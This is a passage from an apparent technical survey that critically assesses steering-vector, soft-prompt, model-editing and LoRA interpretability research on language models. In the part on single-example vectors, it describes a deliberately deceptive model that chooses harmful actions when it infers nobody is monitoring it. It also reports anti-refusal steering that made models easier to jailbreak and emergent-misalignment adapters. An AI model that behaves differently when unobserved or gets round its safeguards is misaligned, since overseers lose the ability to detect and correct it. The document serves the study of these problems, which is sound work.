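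Their estimate of the null space's size has a similar problem. They collected hidden states on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied appreciably. There were 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the layer, and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They treated all other directions as having no effect. But 200 hidden states can't vary in more than 200 directions, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have counted as null whatever the model was like. (The percentages they report seem to come from dividing by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions. Their own formula would give 98.6 per cent for Llama's 57 directions, not 94.3.)

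Changing hidden states along a direction in which they never vary across inputs can have a large effect on the output. In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues used, the dormant unit is zero on every input, yet it has the largest output weight of the three. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't checked whether the directions in which hidden states don't vary are the ones that don't affect the output.

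They also tested the prediction on real replies. For each of five traits, including politeness, they compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Classifiers scored how strongly the replies to 100 new prompts showed the trait. The average scores differed by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, and statisticians conventionally call differences below 0.2 negligible.

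There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, if v is much longer than one, the random vector hardly changes it. Second, the comparison is between two steered models, so a small difference could mean that the vectors are equivalent or that neither has much effect. The results for sentiment in Llama fit the latter explanation rather well. A mean-difference vector and a vector along the direction of greatest variation pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet their scores differed by only 0.19.

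The differences weren't always negligible either. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random directions one at a time, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of ten cases. On prompts like those used to make the vectors, the average was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these differences to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation, which would tend to make the measured difference smaller.

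Their logit measurements are the most direct test. This time the random vector they added was as long as v. The table shows how far v moved the logits from the unsteered model's, and how much further adding the random vector moved them.

| Trait | Qwen, effect of v | Qwen, effect of random vector | Llama, effect of v | Llama, effect of random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
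| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

The random vectors moved the logits 85 to 105 per cent as far as v did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama. Vectors in the null space would have had almost no effect, so these interventions are not equivalent.

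Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion because replacing v with an unrelated random vector moved the logits even further. Adding a random vector to v moved them only 47 to 73 per cent as far as replacing v did. But replacing v subtracts one vector and adds another nearly at right angles to it, so the change is √2 times as long as when a random vector is only added. This difference in length alone would give a ratio of 71 per cent, and Qwen's ratios are between 67 and 73 per cent. Llama's are lower because v affects its logits more than a random vector does, so removing v moves them further.

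A weaker version of the argument still holds. A trait score gives one number per prompt, and to first order each expected score depends only on the component of v along that score's gradient. With 100 prompts there are at most 100 such directions, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions there are at least 3,996 independent ways to change v without changing any expected score to first order. Scoring politeness on 100 prompts therefore can't single out one vector. More prompts would narrow the choice, and so would comparing entire outputs instead of scores.

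Even if only one vector worked, that would not show that it is the model's representation of the concept. A vector's effect on the output depends on how later layers respond to it, but a representation must also be something that earlier layers write. Later layers respond to the dormant unit, but earlier layers do not write to it.

### Vectors trained on a single example

Dunefsky and Cohan found that many vectors trained on one example generalise beyond it, although they might be expected to fit only that example. They trained vectors to make a chosen reply to one prompt more likely, to make it less likely, or to make one reply more likely and another less likely.

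Their clearest test used a model that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively. In fictional scenarios, it chose a harmful action when the text implied that nobody was monitoring it and a harmless one otherwise. Each vector was trained on a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4 per cent of new prompts where it would have chosen the harmless one. Subtracting the vector reversed 83.4 per cent of its harmful choices. As side effects, subtracting it changed 1.1 per cent of the harmless choices, and adding it changed 15.9 per cent of the harmful ones.

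Steering in both directions is better evidence than steering in only one, because a vector that works both ways is less likely to be just disrupting the model. The creators of the test models had tried a mean-difference vector, also using only prompts where the model behaved well, and the model chose harmful actions whether they added or subtracted it. The trained vector also can't have stored the answers to hundreds of scenarios, since it was trained on one.

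For refusal, too, the best vectors transferred to most new requests, but results varied widely with the training example. The vectors had similar effects but very low cosine similarity to one another. If the model represented the behaviour by one direction, training on different examples should have converged towards it. When Dunefsky and Cohan moved gradually from one refusal vector to another, the loss didn't rise along the way. The vectors that work may therefore form a connected region, with nothing special about the ones that training finds.

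Some of the vectors did something other than what their training objective suggests. Those trained to make a model write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In another experiment, an experimenter started Gemma-2-2B-it's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician. The model tends to continue with a phrase like "Just kidding!" and then give the facts. Vectors trained to suppress this self-correction removed the phrase from every reply, but the model still went back to the truth, now without any warning. The vectors controlled only the announcement of the correction, though it would have been natural to call one of them the direction for correcting errors.

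### Reading a vector from its contents

Since behaviour doesn't determine what a vector represents, researchers have tried to interpret the vector itself. One approach is to feed it to a sparse autoencoder, which should break it into labelled directions. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) explains why this goes wrong. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi used 340 pairs of prompts to compute a mean-difference vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They gave the autoencoder this vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros.

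The autoencoder gave almost the same reading for the corrigibility vector and the zero vector. The most active direction had values of 95.0 and 89.1 respectively, and four of the top five directions were the same. The autoencoder adds a fixed bias before computing which directions are active. This bias suits ordinary hidden states, which have much larger norms than steering vectors, so here it outweighed the vector.

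Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary hidden states contain a component that is present regardless of the text, and the autoencoder's bias compensates for it. A mean-difference vector lacks this component because the subtraction removes it.

The autoencoder also can't give a direction a negative value. Of the directions that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the prompts that showed the opposite behaviour. The steering vector should have negative components along these directions, but the autoencoder sets them to zero. A negative component along one direction can also appear as a positive component along another that points roughly the opposite way. Mayne and colleagues found a direction that seemed to be an important part of the vector although it was rarely active on any of the prompts. They suggest decomposing the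 hidden states for each set of prompts first, then subtracting. This would avoid both problems, though errors from the two decompositions could add up.

Translating a soft prompt's vectors into their nearest words can be misleading, even though soft prompts seem easier to interpret because each trained vector stands where a word would. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks with GPT-2, adding a loss term that kept each vector close to the corresponding word of an unrelated text. The 62 texts they used included instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web.

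On average, the prompts were less than 2 per cent less accurate, in relative terms, than prompts trained without the extra term, while about 94 per cent of their words matched the unrelated text. The accuracy of a prompt for judging whether film reviews are positive fell from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent. One prompt for rating reviews on a five-point scale read as a line of computer code for keeping a number within a range. Making the prompts read as correct descriptions of their tasks did not help, as the average loss was again about 1.5 per cent.

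Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons why a trained prompt's translation into words can fail to match what the prompt does. First, each word is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors, so countless prompts have the same translation. Second, the prompt enters before the first layer, so the network's layers can turn small differences within that region into very different behaviour. The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models, and producing it reduced accuracy by 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 but only 0.2 per cent in the largest. It was hard to produce with prompts of only four tokens.

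The experiment shows that a sensible translation of a soft prompt is no evidence that the prompt works the way its words suggest, because a prompt with a nonsensical translation would have worked as well. These prompts are contrived, since the training forced them to read as something else, so the experiment doesn't show that every translation is wrong.

### Where an edit works and where the model keeps the information

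Identity claims are often about a location in the model as well as a direction. For example, a researcher may claim that a model stores a fact in a certain layer, and give as evidence that editing that layer changes the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where information seems to be stored is also the best place to edit it.

Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original hidden states at a few layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. This is a form of patching and involves no training. They also used ROME, the rank-one weight edit, to replace each fact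 with a false one at various layers.

The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success rate was over 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other versions of the task, where the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy sentence, which is almost the same task as tracing.

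They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer may override what the model adds in others. On this view, tracing may correctly identify where the model carries a fact, while editing shows where the fact can be changed. A successful edit is then not evidence that the edited layer held the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with trained interventions. Following an earlier study, they used probes to find the 16 of 1,024 attention heads in a seven-billion-parameter model that best separate true answers from false ones. Adding mean-difference vectors at those heads made the model more truthful, while adding them at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the probes had found where the model represents truthfulness.

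They then replaced the mean-difference vectors with trained edits, which were rank-one LoRAs that could write only through the chosen heads and were trained to favour true answers over false ones. Edits at the 16 heads chosen by the probes worked about as well as tuning all the heads, and so did edits at the 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these edits worked as well as tuning all the heads, though probes had not done well at any of those five heads.

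Each edit changed only the outputs of the chosen heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so even a "single-head" edit could use information from anywhere in that layer. The result shows that many places give an edit enough access to the residual stream to make a model truthful. It would be interesting to test whether edits that both read from and write to a single head work as well.

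Untrained vectors had worked better at the probed heads than at random ones, but training removed the difference. Similarly, learned interventions had effects at places where whole-state patching had little. The original difference between heads is also not entirely reliable because, as Wang and Veitch point out, the probes and the mean-difference vectors came from the same hidden states. Heads where the probes did badly may therefore have given noisy vectors.

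### Vectors that do less or more than their names suggest

A steering vector's effect often varies from prompt to prompt. If the model represented the behaviour by a single direction, a vector along that direction should affect most prompts in the same way. Earlier work found that mean-difference vectors do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied these vectors for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model.

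The steering vectors were more reliable when the individual differences averaged to make them pointed the same way, and when the vector's direction clearly separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. An experimenter can therefore check for a warning sign before steering. If the differences between her polite and rude examples point in many directions, their average may not represent anything the model uses.

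Even if a vector steered the model reliably, that wouldn't show that the model represents the concept along that direction. Braun made vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt, and they worked about equally well despite pointing in distinct directions.

A vector that seems to control only needless refusals on familiar prompts may be changing something broader, which shows up when the prompts change. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* compared five methods, including mean-difference vectors, trained steering vectors and a simple form of ReFT, for stopping chat models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The methods generally reduced these refusals, and the models mostly stayed about as safe as before on ordinary harmful requests. However, the models became easier to manipulate with prompts designed to get around their safeguards, even when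 the training data included examples of proper refusals.

### What would support an identity claim

An identity claim implies that one candidate is right and its rivals are wrong, so the evidence has to distinguish between them. For the politeness vector, the experimenter could first produce rivals by training twenty vectors from different starting values and on different sets of polite replies, then computing a mean-difference vector and a probe direction from texts not used in that training. Using different texts matters because quirks in shared data can make the methods agree.

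If all these vectors point the same way, the researcher has some reason to think that the direction comes from the model and not from her procedure. Partial agreement is also some evidence. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.33, like that between two of the vectors Meral and colleagues fitted to an image generator, isn't a coincidence. But vectors with that cosine share only about a tenth of their squared length. The shared part would be a better candidate for the model's own direction than either vector.

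She should then check whether the unsteered model's hidden states differ along each candidate between polite and rude conversations, as she would for a single vector. Several of the candidates may pass this check.

Erasing each direction in turn is a stricter test. If ordinary politeness declines only when one candidate is erased, and other abilities stay intact, that is much stronger evidence that the model represents politeness with that direction. The direction has to be erased from later layers too, since they might write the information back. More than one direction may still pass this test. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions for refusal that had to work both when added and when removed. They found several, including whole cones of them, as well as orthogonal directions that still influenced one another.

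If no single candidate direction passes but removing the subspace they span does reduce politeness, the experimenter should claim to have found a politeness subspace rather than "the politeness direction". She would then have to show that removing a random subspace of the same dimension has less effect, and that removing a smaller one would not be enough.

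## Can a trained adapter be studied as evidence about the model?

Researchers can find out how a trained vector works even if the original model doesn't use that direction to represent anything. Ordinary fine-tuning may change billions of weights slightly, which is hard to explain. A small adapter confines the change to a few parameters at known places. Those parameters act through the frozen network, so explaining the adapter may also reveal something about the original model.

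A finding can be about the adapter, the tuned model (the frozen network with the adapter running) or the original model (the same network without it), and these are easy to confuse. If a vector points towards the word "sorry", that is a fact about the adapter. The tuned model may depend on a certain attention head to misbehave, even though the head does not play that role in the original model.

### A reasoning vector that chose the first word

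In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. To separate the layers' contributions, they trained a vector at one layer per run and left the rest of the network unchanged. The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The models sampled each token according to its probability, except in the second row.

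| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original model, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The best single vector recovered nearly 90 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning in both models. But always choosing the most likely token closes more than a third of Qwen's gap to full fine-tuning and two thirds of Llama's without any training, so part of the gain may come from making the model's choices less random. When Sinii and colleagues tested the trained vectors with the same decoding rule, several single-layer vectors each did as well as a set of vectors covering every layer.

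The last-layer vector is the easiest to explain because no later layer processes it. The network multiplies its final hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token, so the vector changes a given token's score by roughly the same amount each time the network computes it. In Qwen, the vector aligned most closely with the token "To" (cosine 0.37). On 1,000 prompts, it raised the probability of "To" more than any other token's, mainly at the start of the answer.

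A constant can have such a local effect because the network turns scores into probabilities with an exponential. If the vector adds 2 to the score of "To", it multiplies the odds of "To" by about 7.4. A probability of 20 per cent becomes 65 per cent, but a probability of 0.01 per cent becomes only 0.07 per cent. The vector can therefore change how an answer begins, where "To" is already likely, and hardly affect the middle of a sentence, where it is not.

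Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and made the original Qwen model begin its answers with "To". Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector therefore worked largely by choosing the first word, although its training and score would suggest that it was a reasoning vector. Llama's vector favoured "Step" and had a weaker effect. When Llama always took the most likely token, starting with "Step" worked better than the vector, probably because the vector also interferes with later tokens.

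The penultimate vector passes through one more block, so Sinii and colleagues inserted it at different points in that block to see which parts mattered. Adding it after the attention step, so that only the MLP processed it, kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70 per cent in Llama. In Qwen, the rest came through the values of a single attention head. That head's attention pattern made no difference, because attention weights aₜ add up to one. Adding a constant c to every value vₜ therefore adds c to the head's output, whatever the weights are:

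Σaₜ(vₜ + c) = Σaₜvₜ + c

The head only multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix before it reaches the MLP. A vector trained directly after the attention step scored 38.8 in Qwen, so the penultimate vector doesn't need attention. In the examples Sinii and colleagues examined, the penultimate vector again favoured "To" at the start. Later in the answer it replaced "solution" with "calculations", which may keep the model from finishing too early, and it made line breaks and code comments more likely. The vectors fitted to image generators worked mainly through attention, so researchers can't assume that two trained vectors act through the same components.

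Sinii and colleagues also trained more vectors at layers 14 and 15, each perpendicular to the ones before it. None matched the original, and accuracy fell with each new vector. So although hundreds of perpendicular vectors can make a model write code, we can't assume that every trained vector has that many equivalents.

Vectors trained on one model often helped a closely related model, though usually less than that model's own vectors did. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised the general Qwen2.5-7B from 12.0 to 30.0, compared with 36.4 for its own vectors, but lowered the chat version's score by a point. Llama's base-model vectors raised the chat version from 3.3 to 17.0 with one prompt template but made almost no difference with another (11.8 without them and 11.7 with them). Transfer between the Llama models evidently depended on the prompt format.

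### From the vector to the original model

The last-layer experiments include every step from a finding about the adapter to one about the original model. Multiplying the vector by the output matrix shows that the vector favours "To", which is a fact about the adapter. Running the network with the vector shows that answers now tend to begin with "To", which is a fact about the tuned model. Neither result shows whether the original model could have solved more problems.

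The evidence comes from removing the trained vector and supplying the word "To" by hand, so that the original model writes everything after it. One common word can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the rise in accuracy is good evidence that the model already had the ability to solve them, at least for the problems it solved only with the prefix. The rise doesn't show whether "To" improved the reasoning or only led the model to finish with an answer that the grader could read.

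The experiment doesn't support a use claim, since it doesn't show that the original model ordinarily relies on the vector's direction. It also leaves about a quarter of the last-layer vector's gain unexplained and can't explain how full fine-tuning achieved its larger gain.

An experimenter could study a politeness vector in the same way. If she found that the vector mainly promotes "Thank you" as an opening, she could remove the vector and start the original model's replies with those words. If the rest of each reply then became courteous, she would have learned that the opening words are enough to make the original model courteous, which she could not have learned from the vector's success alone.

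### A LoRA as a measuring instrument

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. On three tests, the adapter recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning. On one of these, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 83.4 to 91.0 per cent, compared with 92.2 per cent for full fine-tuning.

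A rank-one LoRA adds a fixed vector to the output of each matrix it adapts, scaled by a single number, a·x. This LoRA had 448 such numbers, and Ward and colleagues looked for the texts that made each one largest. One was largest on the word "Wait", another on single-letter variables and another on the numbering in names of molecules. A language model rated 22 per cent of them as having one clear meaning, roughly the same rate as for ordinary MLP units. The rate was 62 per cent for the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers.

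Since a·x is a linear probe, these readings also show that the information is present in the hidden states. But these are the tuned model's hidden states, because the LoRA has already changed the earlier layers. To show that the information is present in the original model, a researcher would have to compute a·x with the LoRA switched off.

Knowing when a direction is active also doesn't show what it does. Ward and colleagues tried steering with the LoRA's directions and got inconclusive results. They often needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see any effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait". Switching off parts of the LoRA was more informative. The tuned model still did better than the original without the LoRA's attention parts, but without the MLP parts it did badly on all three tests and fell below the original on one.

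Tools made for the base model may miss part of what an adapter adds. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) finds that a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model could not reconstruct the adapter's contribution, and proposes training a separate one on the difference between the base and adapted models.

### Do base models already know how to reason?

Reasoning models often abandon a line of thought and try another, which researchers call backtracking. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B does this, but Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek trained it from, does not. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran both models on reasoning written by the distilled model. They computed a mean-difference vector for each model, using its hidden states from shortly before backtracking began.

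The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. Either one made the distilled model backtrack more, but neither had this effect on the base model. The base model's hidden states therefore already contain a signal that tends to precede backtracking, and fine-tuning seems to have trained the model to backtrack in response to it. These results support a presence claim about the base model and a control claim about the distilled one, but not the claim that the base model could already backtrack.

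Even in the distilled model, the signal explains only part of the behaviour. It appears in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, got much better results from base models. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector in the base model for each category. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution and the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's hidden state to select a category and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

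For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap between base and reasoning model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The largest hybrid, with 32 billion parameters, scored 95.5 per cent on school word problems, compared with 69.5 for the base model and 97.2 for the reasoning model. For four models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's written solutions, the hybrids recovered only 11 per cent of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new ones.

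The imitation results fit the backtracking experiment well. The hybrid recovered essentially nothing for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, one of the four imitation pairs and the same pair that did not share a backtracking response. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may instead have failed to find good vectors for these models.

Both the choice of categories and the trained vectors contributed to the hybrid's performance. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, recovery fell from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent when the hybrid chose categories at random. When random vectors of the same length replaced the trained ones, the base model did worse than with no steering. The frozen layers therefore respond usefully to these particular directions, which is evidence about the base model.

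However, the hybrid gets its timing from a model that can often solve the problem. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, applied to 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens, can't carry enough information to dictate correct answers. But in a 500-token solution with 60 steered tokens, choosing among 15 vectors each time could convey up to 234 bits, while specifying a whole number below a thousand takes only 10. Counting bits therefore doesn't rule out that the choices encode an answer, though this seems unlikely when they are between categories such as checking and calculating.

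A stronger test of the base model would time the steering without consulting a model that might be able to solve the problem. Venhoff and colleagues came closest when they steered at random positions. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid still recovered 28 per cent of the gap, while the smaller one did slightly worse than its base model. The title's claim that base models know how to reason is therefore better supported for individual steps than for whole solutions.

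### Adapters that make a model misbehave

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and a single rank-one LoRA is enough to cause it. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found that separately tuned models develop similar directions for the misbehaviour, and that intervening on these directions could suppress it across models. A natural explanation is that the direction already existed in the original model and training amplified it.

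Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved in emergent misalignment. They trained three LoRAs for the same three-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each tuned model, they computed the mean difference between hidden states on harmful and harmless answers. They then copied one head's output at a time from the tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original in the direction of that difference.

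Three heads were among the top five in all three models, which is very unlikely to be chance. Even if only the 96 heads in the six layers that contained the top-five heads had been candidates, three random sets of five would share 0.014 heads on average. Haseeb and Tahir then ran each tuned model after replacing the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent and harmful.

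| Training data | Tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers remained as coherent as before. The replacement values came from the original model and were not trained to reduce harm, so this is good evidence that the tuned models use these heads to misbehave, although the test covered only nine prompts. Training on three subjects led to the same heads, so something about the original network probably makes it easy for training to produce this behaviour through them. This doesn't show that the heads carried a tendency to misbehave before training.

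A solution that is easy for a LoRA to learn may not be the one that full fine-tuning learns. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used both methods to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to 3.4 per cent of general questions after low-rank LoRA training and 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. Rank-one training moved the hidden states towards the misalignment direction (cosine 0.17), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it (−0.10).

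Their explanation is that the direction offers a shortcut. A small update can lower the loss on insecure code by making the model generally worse-behaved, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the code itself. Full fine-tuning also used twice the LoRA's learning rate, so capacity may not be the only cause. Either way, researchers who studied only adapters would have concluded that training on insecure code uses this direction, which would have been false for full fine-tuning of this model.

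Drake and Eberstadt also tested the direction outside the model it came from. When they added it to another model that shared only pretraining with the source model, 2.83 per cent of the answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent when they added random directions. This suggests that the response to the direction comes at least partly from pretraining, though the effect is small. Removing the direction from a model with more obvious misbehaviour cut its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent.

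Yet steering a model away from the direction while it trained on bad medical advice raised its share of misaligned answers from about 24 to 50 per cent. So a direction that helps produce a behaviour in a finished model isn't necessarily needed for training to create that behaviour.

Measurements of the adapter can also be misleading. Earlier work had found that the direction of a rank-one LoRA turned suddenly during training, and linked this turn to the onset of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained such a LoRA on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw a turn only in the first phase, and across training such signs did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

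At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model and protect it from further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the cured model again. The apparent protection had come from the difference in length, and nobody could have learned that from the LoRA's weights alone.

### Traces of narrow training

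Narrow training data can mark a model so strongly that researchers find traces of it almost anywhere they look. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that various teams had tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact, hiding a word or giving bad advice. They ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states at each of the first five tokens.

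These texts were unrelated to the training data, but the differences still revealed its subject. When Minder and colleagues translated the differences into words, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject, depending on the kind of model. The words for one model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks" and "investments". Adding the difference to the tuned model's hidden states made it produce text much like its training data.

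GPT-5 was asked to work out from the hidden-state results what each model had been trained for. When it could also ask the models five questions, it identified the general purpose in 91 per cent of cases and gave a largely complete description in 30 per cent. Without the hidden-state results, the figures were 39 and 1 per cent, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by adding a constant bias towards baking whatever the text, much like a steering vector. To test this, they took the average difference between the tuned and original models' hidden states and, along that direction, replaced the tuned model's values with the original's. Predictions of the training data got worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the bias helped only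 on the narrow data. The result for the third model was hard to interpret because replacing values along almost any direction disrupted it.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakened the traces. In one Llama model, adding one part ordinary text to ten parts training data removed them almost completely, though the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace.

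For this reason, Minder and colleagues doubt that narrowly tuned models are realistic test cases. An interpretability method may succeed on them because narrow training left a constant signal that broader training would not leave. Their collection included six models with emergent misalignment, so the same doubt applies to research on emergent misalignment. A mean difference between harmful and harmless answers may also partly reflect the subject or style of the training data, as Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge about their own directions.

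Agreement between models trained on medicine, finance and sport makes a purely subject-specific explanation less likely, but all three datasets consist of confident bad advice in a similar format. The mixing experiments used models trained on false facts, so it would be useful to retrain the misaligned models with ordinary text mixed in and check whether they still misbehave and still share the same heads.

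## What separates an interpretability experiment from lightweight fine-tuning?

Researchers have proposed at least six criteria for telling an interpretability experiment from fine-tuning. Five concern the method, and one concerns the conclusion that a researcher draws from it. Seven cases show where the criteria work and where they break down:

- a steering vector, trained on desired replies, that an engineer has folded into a bias
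- LoReFT, which calculates new coordinates for a subspace
- DAS, which uses the same formula but copies the coordinates from another run
- a mean-difference vector that an engineer uses only for control
- a vector trained to change later hidden states as much as possible, with no target behaviour
- training that can only turn the features of a sparse autoencoder up or down
- fine-tuning the model's weights until its hidden states line up with a mean-difference vector

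In the table, "yes" means that the case counts as interpretability by that criterion.

| Case | Changes no weights | Trains few numbers | Uses no gradients | Objective refers to the network's own states or counterfactual outputs | Edits only features named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded steering vector | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| LoReFT | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| DAS | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
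| Averaged vector, for control only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vector without a target | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Vector tuned into the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The averaged vector meets four of the five criteria and DAS meets only three, even though the engineer using the averaged vector isn't trying to learn anything about the model.

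### Changing activations instead of weights

The most common criterion for interpretability is that a method changes only hidden states and leaves every weight fixed. This criterion fails for a steering vector that has been folded into a bias. The model's outputs are the same as when the vector was added to the hidden states, so the vector is just as informative, but it is now a change to the model's parameters. Researchers already describe steering vectors as biases. Braun defines steering as adding "a learned bias to the activations", and *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* adds its vectors as a bias term in the MLP's output. Engineers treat training a model's biases as fine-tuning. BitFit, one of the fine-tuning methods that *ReFT* uses for comparison, trains little besides biases.

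An engineer can turn a steering vector into a LoRA without training anything. In many language models, hidden states have a very large value along one direction, and that value is nearly the same for every token. A rank-one LoRA adds (a·x)u, where x is the hidden state. If the value is always close to 500, the engineer can choose a so that a·x is the value divided by 500. Then a·x is always about 1, and the LoRA adds almost exactly u. The engineer sets u to the steering vector and adds the LoRA to the model's weights.

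The criterion also fails in the other direction, since an edit to hidden states can reproduce a fine-tuned model exactly without changing any weights, though the edit may be complex. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (Adila and Cooper, 2025) replaced the exact edit with its best linear approximation, which matched the fine-tuned model about as well as ReFT did, or worse. Some interpretability experiments also change weights. For example, a researcher may set an attention head's output weights to zero to see what the model can no longer do.

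The distinction still matters in practice, because an engineer can easily switch a vector on for one user and off for another.

### Training few parameters

The second criterion limits how many parameters a method may train. By that standard, TinyLoRA, which trains 13, would be among the clearest examples of interpretability, but it is a fine-tuning method judged by mathematics scores. A sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features for hidden states of 2,304 coordinates has about 147 million weights, far more than most LoRAs, yet few people would call it fine-tuning.

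No sensible limit on the number of trained parameters would separate DAS from LoReFT, since LoReFT trains only about twice as many at the same rank. A method that trains few parameters can also do what fine-tuning does. LoReFT trained 0.0039 per cent as many parameters as Llama-2 7B contains, and the base model then followed instructions well enough to beat an older OpenAI model in 85.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 80.9 per cent for full fine-tuning.

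An adapter's parameter count limits how much it can store, so the count is relevant to whether the ability was already latent in the model, but not to whether the model uses the direction the adapter found.

### Avoiding gradient training

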